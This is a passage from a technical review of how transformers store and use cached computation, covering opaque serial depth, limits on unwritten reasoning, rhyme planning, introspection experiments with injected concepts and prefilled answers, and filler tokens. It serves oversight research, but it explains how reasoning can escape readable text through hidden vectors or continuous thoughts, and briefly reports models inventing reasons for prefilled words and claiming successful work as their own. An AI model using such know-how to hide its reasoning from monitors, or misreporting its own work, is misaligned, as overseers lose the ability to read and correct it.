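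Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, varied only the cache, whereas the experiments above varied the whole run. A model with 14 billion weights worked on 200 graduate-level science questions, and Lorup stopped each run partway. One copy then continued with a cache built token by token, as in normal generation, and another with a cache recomputed from the same tokens in a single pass. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two copies' continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions, typically after about 88 identical tokens, and their final answers differed on 49. The number of correct answers changed only from 93 to 95, because the changes helped about as often as they hurt. In 32-bit arithmetic, the continuations were identical on every question.

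Lorup then transplanted all the cached keys and values from one run into the other, changing nothing else. In all 24 of the differing cases chosen for this test, the continuation followed the transplanted cache, in both directions. The same happened in all 43 differing cases from a later version of the model. The text was identical in each pair, so the difference must have come from the cache. This is direct evidence that a cache can affect the output through something that isn't in the text, though here it was only rounding error.

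Repeating the original order of arithmetic removed the difference, as it had in the tests by Li and colleagues. When Lorup rebuilt 12 caches one token at a time, they matched the originals bit for bit. On a busy server, though, nobody normally records the batch sizes needed to repeat that order.

This causes trouble for researchers who want to know which word in a model's reasoning led to its answer. They cut the text at a word, substitute another, let the model continue from each version and compare the results. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) found that starting from the text instead of the stored cache often changed the estimated effect of a word, such as from helpful to neutral. These changes were 14 to 28 percentage points more common than between two identical runs from the stored cache. They largely cancelled out in averages, but not when a researcher used the estimates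 to pick out individual words.

The remedy is to compute the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. With software that does this, Matteson's difference fell to exactly zero. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the original version of this software slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and guarantees identical results only on one type of chip. The paper's own software, ReproFuse, gives bit-for-bit identical results across different types of chip.

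## Which way information can travel: the depth limit on cached activations

Later steps can use cached activations, but they can't run them through the whole network again. When a result is computed in a late layer, later positions can use it only in the few layers that remain. It returns to the first layer only if the model writes it out as a token.

### Up and to the right

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. The residual stream carries results up each column, and attention carries them to the right along each row. Results can't move left, because the mask stops a position from attending to later ones, or down, because no layer takes input from a layer above it.

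A layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, before it produces its own output. Layer 2's output at "Fido" therefore goes into layer 3's key and value for "Fido", and layer 3 can read it at "is", "a" and every later word. Layers 1 and 2 cannot read it at those positions. When the model starts on "is", the entries for "Fido" at every layer are already in memory, but each layer can use only its own entries.

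In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off, in which results from later layers are stronger because more computation went into them, but less of the network remains to process them further.

This arrangement lets a computer process all positions of a training text in parallel, one layer at a time. With four layers and 1,000 tokens, that takes four rounds. If the bottom layer at each position could use the top layer's output from the previous position, the computer would have to finish each position before starting the next, which would take 4,000 rounds.

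### An example with four layers

Suppose each layer of a four-layer model can perform one arithmetic operation. The text gives the number 2 and then six instructions: double it, add 3, double it, add 1, double it, subtract 4. Layer 1 computes 4, layer 2 computes 7, layer 3 computes 14 and layer 4 computes 15. The model has run out of layers with two instructions left.

These four operations don't have to happen at the same position. The 4 can stay in the cache for a thousand tokens before layer 2 retrieves it at a later position, and the delay doesn't use up any layers. But only three operations can follow the 4, whatever their positions, two can follow the 7, and one can follow the 14. In general, a result from layer k of a model with L layers can pass through at most L − k more layers.

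The 15 isn't in the cache, because the model has no layer above the fourth to make a key and value from it. A larger cache or a longer prompt wouldn't help. If the model writes "15", the number enters at the bottom of the next column, where layer 1 computes 30 and layer 2 computes 26.

The limit applies to operations that need earlier results, and some tasks only look like long chains of such operations. Doubling a number and adding 3 gives 2x + 3, which a model can work out before x is known. In layer 1, three positions could each combine two instructions, giving 2x + 3, 2x + 1 and 2x − 4. Layer 2 could merge the first two expressions into 4x + 7, and layer 3 could merge that with the last into 8x + 10. Layer 4 could then substitute x = 2 to get 26, so a model that had learned this method would need no written steps.

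### Many routes, few layers

The pseudonymous writer janus has drawn attention to how many routes this grid offers. To get from one cell to another that is n layers higher and m positions further right, information has to make n moves up and m moves right, in any order. The number of routes is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

Information that moves up one layer and across two positions can take three routes, because it can go up at the starting position, the middle one or the final one. For 12 layers and 1,000 positions, there are about 2 × 10²⁷ routes.

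janus uses this to argue that language models can, in principle, draw on their own earlier internal states, and that people who call this impossible have misunderstood the architecture. The conclusion is correct, though it doesn't need such a large number. One head that retrieves one value is enough to bring a past internal state into the present step.

The number of routes is a poor measure of how much information gets through, because all the routes end in the same hidden state, which in GPT-2-small has 768 numbers however many routes lead to it. It is an even worse measure of further processing, since each of the 2 × 10²⁷ routes passes through exactly 12 layers. The grid stores plenty of the model's past computation, but the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build on it.

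### Counting operations instead of layers

Counting layers gives only a rough limit, because one layer can contain more successive operations than another and some new designs have no clear layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah therefore count elementary operations. They treat a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which applies a function to one number or combines two, for example by adding or multiplying them. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A network's depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Without the size restriction, an enormous lookup table could replace a long calculation.

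Opaque serial depth is then the greatest depth of any stretch between points that someone has marked as readable, such as the sampled tokens.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the researchers measure the circuit formed by the network's own operations, whose depth is an upper bound on the minimum. Their algorithm starts at each marked point and works backwards through everything that fed into it, stopping wherever it meets another marked point. It then adds up the operations along the deepest branch. Because a gate combines only two numbers, a sum of eight numbers takes three rounds, with four pairs in the first, two in the second and one in the third. A sum of n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

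Gemma 3 1B, the smaller relative of the model in the earlier examples, has 26 layers and hidden states of 1,152 numbers. A dot product with such a vector has depth 12, of which the multiplications take 1, since they can all happen at once, and the sum takes 11. A full layer comes to 169 if it attends only to the last 512 positions, and to 151 + 2 log₂ T if it attends to all T positions in the text. The model has 22 layers of the windowed kind and 4 of the other. The embedding adds 19, the final normalization 17 and the token scores 12:

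19 + 22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 17 + 12 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490. Text length accounts for only 120 of this. Doubling the text would double the size of the cache but add only 8 to the bound, so a model's memory can grow greatly while the longest chain of unwritten operations stays almost the same. The bound also grows slowly with model size. Gemma 3 27B has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is 11,662, only 2.6 times as high.

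The researchers also wrote a program that computes such bounds. It overestimates by about 28% because it misses simplifications that a person would spot. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. The comparison is weak evidence, since the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers while Gemma had 48, and they tested the mixture-of-experts model on texts of only 512 tokens.

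Other designs change how the bound grows. Let L be the number of layers, D the size of the hidden state and C the number of continuous thoughts, the hidden states that some experimental models take as input in place of tokens. Up to constant factors, the bounds are

ordinary transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent layers: (L + T) × log D

continuous thoughts: L × C × (log T + log D)

In an ordinary transformer, a result can move right to a later position without an extra step for each token it passes. A recurrent layer updates its memory at every token, so each move to the right can add a step. Each continuous thought lets a result return to the first layer, which adds another pass through the network. With 26 layers and 1,000 tokens or thoughts, and ignoring logarithms, the longest path has 26 steps in an ordinary transformer, 1,026 with recurrent layers and 26,000 with continuous thoughts.

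Sheffield and colleagues reach a much lower figure for the recurrent layers in current hybrids. A program normally adds the key-value products in a linear-attention memory one token at a time, but it could add 1,000 of them in pairs and finish in 10 rounds. The updates in Mamba and DeltaNet layers are more complicated, but they can also be computed in parallel. Since the definition uses the shallowest circuit, these layers make a model only moderately deeper than an ordinary transformer. The bound with T still describes older recurrent networks, which have no general parallel method because they apply a nonlinear function between tokens.

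### Deciding which steps are readable

All these figures depend on which points someone marks as readable. If sampled tokens didn't count as readable, an ordinary model's opaque serial depth would grow with every word it wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the decision to judgment, but suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point, or asking what training optimized that point to do.

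Sheffield and colleagues propose a fixed standard that counts an output as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which depends on how developers built and trained the model. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, which can include code or images. Practically every token must have got its meaning from that training, which excludes continuous thoughts, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens. Developers must not have converted the tokens into a code for something else, such as the model's own hidden states. The standard also rules out training that sends gradients back through the tokens, which treats a token as an adjustable number and can pull it away from its ordinary meaning.

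The resulting measure, NLS depth, uses more flexible gates, each of which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with a context of S tokens, it is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count by hand gives 1,954, less than half of the earlier 4,490 for the same model. The model's computation is the same in both cases, so figures from the two methods can't be compared directly.

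Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. Depth among these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. A model that took 1,000 continuous thoughts would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Messages between agents add depth if they are hidden vectors, but not if they are ordinary text.

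An advantage of this standard is that a company can work out a model's NLS depth before training it. Its drawback is that it ignores how readable the text is, so a model's NLS depth stays the same even if later training garbles its reasoning.

Depth can also come from operations that contribute almost nothing to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalizes small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 100 to the depth twice in each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. The procedure has no learned weights, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high score as a flaw in their definition. Even without such operations, the measure gives only an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, and a model may do much less.

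### Tracking five cups

Whether this limit hurts a model's performance depends on the problem. The standard test is state tracking, which means following something as events change it, such as the order of five cups while someone swaps them. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), language models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty combining events, since each new state depends on everything before it.

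Some states need very little depth. To find out whether a lamp is on after a thousand presses of its switch, you only need to know whether the number of presses is odd. When cups are swapped, the order of the swaps matters too. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives BCADE, while the opposite order gives CABDE. For up to four cups, a fixed number of counting stages can still replace the step-by-step work, because the rearrangements form a solvable group. The rearrangements of five cups, known as S₅, do not form a solvable group, and nobody has found such a shortcut for them.

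The pairing method from the arithmetic example still works. Two rearrangements in a row equal one rearrangement, so a model can merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same construction to analyse a puzzle about tracing crossing lines. A series of 1,024 swaps takes 10 rounds. Longer series take more rounds, but a model has a fixed number of layers.

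The two sides of this gap correspond to the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is high enough, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The paper defines NC¹ as the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is also how the number of merging rounds grows.

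Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its number of layers is fixed and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking S₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a transformer could track five cups through a series of any length, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

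Complexity theorists generally believe that the classes differ, but this was still a conjecture in November 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving that a specific problem lies outside TC⁰ "a central open problem". That month, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought separation for circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in a blog post that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

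With less precise arithmetic, the limit doesn't depend on the conjecture. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a proof that transformers fall within a smaller class, AC⁰, if their precision is constant and they round after every operation. AC⁰ circuits also have constant depth, but they use only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. Tracking cups includes this problem, because the order of two cups swapped repeatedly depends on whether the number of swaps is odd.

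All of these limits concern series of unlimited length, and a model with a fixed number of layers could still handle very long ones. If each of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers merged neighbouring pairs, the model could follow 2²⁶ swaps, or about 67 million, far more than fit in its 32,768-token window. So the theorems don't explain why a real model loses track within its window. A likelier reason is that training didn't teach it a general method. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that trained models often learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they trained on and fail beyond them.

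### What writing adds

If a model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, it no longer needs to merge anything. Each update uses only the latest order and the next swap, so the work per update stays small no matter how many swaps came before. The model has to write at least one token per swap, and it has to produce these tokens one after another.

Writing helps even more with problems that have no known method like merging pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Ordinary computers can do this in polynomial time, but circuits of logarithmic depth can't if widely believed conjectures hold.

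Writing helps with problems that need many steps in sequence. Suppose a prompt describes a circuit with 10,000 gates, each of which needs the result of the one before. A model with a few dozen layers probably can't work out the final output in one pass, but it can write the value of one gate per token. For each gate, it looks up the input values in the text and applies one simple operation, which takes only a few layers. After 10,000 tokens, it has the answer. Evaluating a circuit is as hard as any problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, so in principle a shallow transformer that writes enough can solve all of them. Writing 10,000 dots wouldn't have the same effect, because a dot doesn't carry a gate's value back to the bottom layer.

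## What models store in the cache for later use

An ordinary transformer can use the results of earlier computation, but that doesn't mean trained models prepare any of those results for later use. The model caches keys and values whether or not a later position will need them.

### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why the cache might hold results that are useful at later positions. The first, which it calls pre-caching, is that the model computes something that doesn't help its current prediction but will help a later one. The second, breadcrumbs, is that the results that help most now also happen to help later.

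Training can produce pre-caching, where a model stores information at one position for use at later ones, because correcting a prediction also changes the computation at earlier positions. If a model predicts the wrong word after "Fido is a", the correction changes how the model computes at "a" and how it computes the keys and values at "Fido" and "is", which the prediction used. Wu and colleagues removed the correction to earlier positions, so that training improved only each position's own prediction. A model with this "myopic" training can still use whatever is in its cache, but it isn't trained to store information there for later.

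They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The model must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. The output at a position never depends on the sine of its own number, so computing that sine there helps only later positions. A two-layer model with ordinary training still computed it there, even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions and about 90% of the sines were never needed. With the switch on at 30% of positions, this model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

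On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its average next-token loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when no position could use information from earlier ones. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier positions, which suggests that most of the useful information in a small model's cache is a by-product of predicting the immediate next token. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in a second set of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and today's leading models are much larger. In a multiplication task, the researchers also found signs that useful computation at filler tokens depends on pre-caching.

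Later studies also found that models prepare only a short way ahead in most text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to predict the token eight places ahead. On general text, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before an output mostly concerns the next few tokens but extends further in tasks that require it.

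### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is one such task, because the end of a line has to rhyme with a word from the line before. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write word by word, without much forethought.

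To study the model's internal computation, researchers trained a second network to reproduce it using 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, it ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

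The researchers then suppressed both rhyme words and added a feature for "green", testing one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. Adding a planned word could also change the rest of the line. After an opening about the moon's gentle light, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

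This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku stored a planned word at the newline and used it several tokens later. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features missed plans in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

### Rhymes in open models

Attempts to find the same thing in open models have had mixed results. Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes on the hidden state at the newline could often predict the rhyme word the model would go on to write, and this signal was stronger in larger models. But a probe can't show that the model uses the information, so they took a couplet whose first line ended in a word like "fright" and replaced the hidden state at the newline, in one layer, with one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

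In Gemma 3 27B, making this change at layer 33 of 62 produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines. Changing the hidden state at the rhyme word worked in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30, because attention had copied the information to the newline by then. Five attention heads did most of the copying. Since the rhyme reaches the newline about halfway through the network, later words can use this copy only in the upper half.

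In every other model tested, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, changing the newline had almost no effect, while changing the rhyme word did. These models took the rhyme from "fright" when producing the rhyming word, even though a probe could find the rhyme at the newline.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the newline in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing the newline's hidden state at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin replaced nothing. When Jacopin added a word's features at the newline, the word came first in the line instead of last in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin thinks these results limit where Anthropic's finding applies but do not refute it.

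Open models also show little sign of writing towards a rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme. The researchers then removed the change but kept the words these models had written leading up to the new rhyme. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one.

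*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes that a model should count as planning only if a stored representation causes both the planned word and the words that make it fit. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" comes next. When writing couplets, even large models seldom plan far ahead.

### Asking a model whether it meant to say something

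A model could also use stored results to judge text already in its own turn, which users and developers can prefill with words the model didn't generate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave Claude models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread", then asked in the next user message whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

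A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" is an unlikely answer, as another reader could, or by looking up what it had been about to say. Just before the answer, the model had computed a prediction, perhaps "time", and the keys and values from that computation were still in the cache.

To find out which, Lindsey changed the activations but not the text. Lindsey recorded the hidden state of a model about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a vector for the concept of bread. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states at one layer, on the tokens of the sentence about the clock, put the concept in the cache before the prefilled answer. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often and sometimes claimed to have meant it.

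Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching concept reduced the disavowals more than a random other concept did, so the effect wasn't just a general disturbance. Adding the matching concept after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the question, didn't have a similar effect. Both results are what one would expect if the model compares the prefilled word with a stored intention.

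Attention could make this comparison, because it scores how well a query matches a key. Lindsey suggests some heads may use the written word as the query and the intended word as the key. Suppose the first number in each vector represents "time" and the second represents "bread". A model that was about to say "time" has stored the key (1, 0). The prefilled "bread" gives the query (0, 1), so the score is 0 and the word looks like an accident. If the injection changes the key to (1, 0.8), the score rises to 0.8 and the word looks intended. This is only a hypothesis, since the experiment didn't identify any such heads.

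The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it appeared only in a certain range of layers, peaking just past the middle. Lindsey graphs its size across layers and injection strengths but doesn't give an overall rate. All the trials used the same wording, so the effect may depend on the prompt. The model's explanations were also unreliable. When it accepted "bread" as its own, it invented a reason for having thought of it, and in one example it then retreated from that reason.

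The paper's best-known results come from a different test. Lindsey told the model that a thought might be injected and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injection continued while the model answered, so this test can't show that the model remembered anything from an earlier position.

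### Changing the cache in open models

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, describe an experiment that does test memory. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the program was building the cache for the first exchange of a conversation. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the concept couldn't affect it. They then stopped the injection, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes".

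On its own, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how models can access their earlier internal states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The cache must have carried the difference, because the text was the same with and without the injection. The layers near the top also contained some information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about 1.4 bits out of a possible 3.2. But the model's "yes" was not a reliable report of the injection, because with a poetic document in the prompt, the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 46.9% to 30.2%.

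Other replications also suggest that models notice an injection more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that something was wrong but often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and traced the ability mostly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Noticing something unusual wouldn't alone explain Lindsey's result with prefilled words, because the injected concept had to match the word.

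G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a stored intention in Llama 3.1 70B by transplanting part of the cache. In one case, they asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. The model tends to choose the same food each time, which suggests that it settles on one before it starts writing. The researchers instead prefilled the start of an answer about haggis.

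Across five such topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's message with those from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the reverse test, they transplanted the haggis entries after the model had freely chosen another food. This could make the model wrongly report a prefill for all eight topics tested.

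The transplant worked even when the researchers did it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. Whether this check amounts to control depends on what the model does with the result.

G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit kind of recognition. Post-trained models are more certain of the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, and this difference grows with model size. Part of this difference comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. That signal doesn't explain the verdicts about prefilling, because transplanting only the part of the change related to surprise and uncertainty didn't change the verdicts.

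### Clues in the text

Models can also recognize some prefilled text without remembering any intention. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then prefilled an argument for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where the researchers had inserted them, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of prefills in its reasoning.

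Style was a major clue. Claude models detected prefilled reasoning more often when a different model had reworded it, but they weren't consistently more likely to abandon the argument. That depended mainly on whether the argument went against their usual preference. In transcripts of coding work, Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and some other models were more likely to claim work as their own when it was successful. All of these clues are in the text, so a model could use them without keeping a record of what it had meant to write.

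*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some evidence of what happens inside a model when it is prefilled with text that goes against its preferences. Its method estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely, on average, at the current position or any later one. In a Claude model prefilled with such text, these words included "BUT". The model had therefore computed an objection that could affect what it wrote next. But this doesn't show that it remembered an earlier intention, because its preferences come from training and it could have compared the text with them while reading it.

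### A stored intention or a second reading

In an ordinary run, the text determines the cache, so a model that looks up its earlier prediction can give the same verdict as one that works it out again from the words. Tests that change only the text, like those of Wang and colleagues, therefore can't distinguish the two. Tests that change the cache can distinguish them, but only if the change affects the stored prediction without changing the model's understanding of the prompt.

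Lindsey's injection may have affected both. It was applied to the tokens of the sentence, not at the position where the model was about to answer. It might have made a sentence about a clock seem related to bread, so that "bread" seemed a reasonable answer when the model attended to the earlier conversation. In a separate check, the model could still copy the sentence during the injection, which shows that it had access to the words but not that it associated them with the same things as before.

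The transplant by G. and Lindsey has a more obvious problem, because the new entries came from a prompt that named haggis. If the model only looked back at the user's request, that request would now be for haggis, so an answer about haggis would no longer seem odd. A better test would take the entries from another open-ended prompt that doesn't mention haggis but leads the model to choose it.

The experiment by vgel and colleagues avoids this problem. Nothing in the text mentioned the injected concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from the words. But the researchers supplied the concept, and they asked the model whether someone had injected a thought, not what it had intended to say. The experiment shows that a model can report on something stored only in its cache, but not that it stores intentions there in ordinary use.

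The rhyme experiments come closer, because they compare the newline, where a plan might be stored, with the rhyme word, from which the model could work out the plan again. Most open models relied on the rhyme word. Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline, but Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the model may have stored only a sound there. Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are the strongest evidence of a stored plan, because they changed features for particular words, and the rest of the line changed to suit the new ending.

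## Filler tokens: extra computation behind uninformative text

When a model checks a rhyme or a prefilled answer, it can often infer from the words what it might also have stored. A row of dots between a question and its answer doesn't allow this inference. If a model answers more accurately with the dots than without them, the gain must come from computation at those positions or from some side effect of having them there.

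### More columns, the same number of layers

Suppose a program puts 100 dots after a question to GPT-2-small. Each dot adds a column to the grid of layers and positions. A dot's initial embedding depends only on the dot token and its position, so it contains nothing about the question. In layer 1, the attention heads at that dot can use information from the question's words, so its hidden states can differ between questions from then on. Across all layers, each dot adds 18,432 numbers to the cache, which the position that produces the answer can use.

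The extra columns matter because one position can gather only a limited amount of information in each layer. GPT-2-small has 12 heads per layer, so the last position before the answer gets 12 weighted averages of earlier values. A hundred dots add another 1,200 per layer. The model can use different dots to retrieve and process different parts of the question in parallel.

Dots don't lengthen the chain of operations, though, because a dot doesn't carry any result from the upper layers back to the bottom layer. For Gemma 3 1B, adding 100 dots to a 1,000-token prompt increases total computation by about a tenth, but raises the bound on opaque serial depth only from 4,450 to 4,458.

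The mask also prevents dots placed before a question from attending to it, so they can't contribute any computation towards the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on multiplying four-digit numbers without written working. Accuracy was 71.8% with no filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4% with the same filler before it.

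### What padding adds in theory

Theorists call such tokens padding and ask which problems a transformer can solve only with padding. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that padding can't take a transformer out of TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Suppose a transformer that reads N tokens corresponds to a circuit with N³ gates. Adding n² dots to an input of n tokens increases the circuit to roughly n⁶ gates, which is still polynomial, and doesn't change its depth. So dots don't help a model track five cups through any number of swaps, if complexity theorists are right that this problem lies outside TC⁰.

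Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that enough padding reaches this limit. Their method uses each dot to check one possibility. Suppose the input is ten numbers, labelled 0 to 9, and the question is whether some three of them add up to zero. The method appends 1,000 dots, numbered 000 to 999. Dot 427 fetches inputs 4, 2 and 7, adds them up, and stores 1 if the sum is zero and 0 otherwise.

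Attention then combines the results one digit at a time. Each dot averages the results of the ten dots that share its first two digits. If any of the ten stored a 1, the average is at least 0.1, so comparing it with a threshold of 0.05 shows whether some third number completes that pair. Two more rounds do the same for the other two digits. Because the causal mask stops a dot from attending to later ones, the proof gives each layer its own copy of the row of dots, and each copy attends to the one before it.

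The same method works for any fixed statement about the input built from "some", "all" and "most". With k variables and n inputs, the method needs about nᵏ dots, and each step in the statement takes one layer. Logicians had already shown that such statements describe exactly the problems in TC⁰, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and enough dots can solve any of them.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use one dot for each gate and one for each wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers carry out one circuit layer by copying values to the wires and then combining them at the gates. With constant-precision numbers, this covers all of AC⁰, the smaller class without threshold gates, and they prove that a transformer without dots can't cover all of it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found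 that such results hold for several types of attention and model widths, as long as each position has enough memory to index the others.

London and Kanade also prove that dots can't replace layers. For any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that no model with that many layers can, even if both get polynomially many dots.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They can also require impractically many dots. Checking every triple of tokens in a 1,000-token prompt this way would take a billion dots, while experiments use at most a few hundred. The theorems therefore explain how dots could help, but can't be used to predict whether they will help a particular model.

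### Teaching a small model to use dots

Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues report that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial models did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Sachan asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to produce unrelated text, such as "a b c d e", before solving a problem, and it didn't help any of them.

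Filler dots are the same for every question, but the hidden states above them can depend on the question. Whether those states contain anything useful depends on what the model has learned to do there. A commenter on Sachan's post argued that filler should never help, because text that is the same for every task can't provide information about any of them. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model can also use the hidden states.

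One way to teach a model to use filler tokens is to include them in its training. London and Kanade describe work by Goyal and colleagues, who pre-trained a model with up to 50 special pause tokens before its response. The model did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports mixed results from adding the tokens only in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a related design called gist tokens, which a model is trained to use to summarize a long text in a few positions. If a program drops the text but keeps the cache entries for those positions, the entries hold information that the remaining text doesn't.

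Pfau and colleagues wanted to know what kind of training a model needs before it can use plain dots. They chose the task of finding three items in a list that add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the sums ignore carries, so 7 + 2 + 1 counts as 0. One of their small examples has four items:

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

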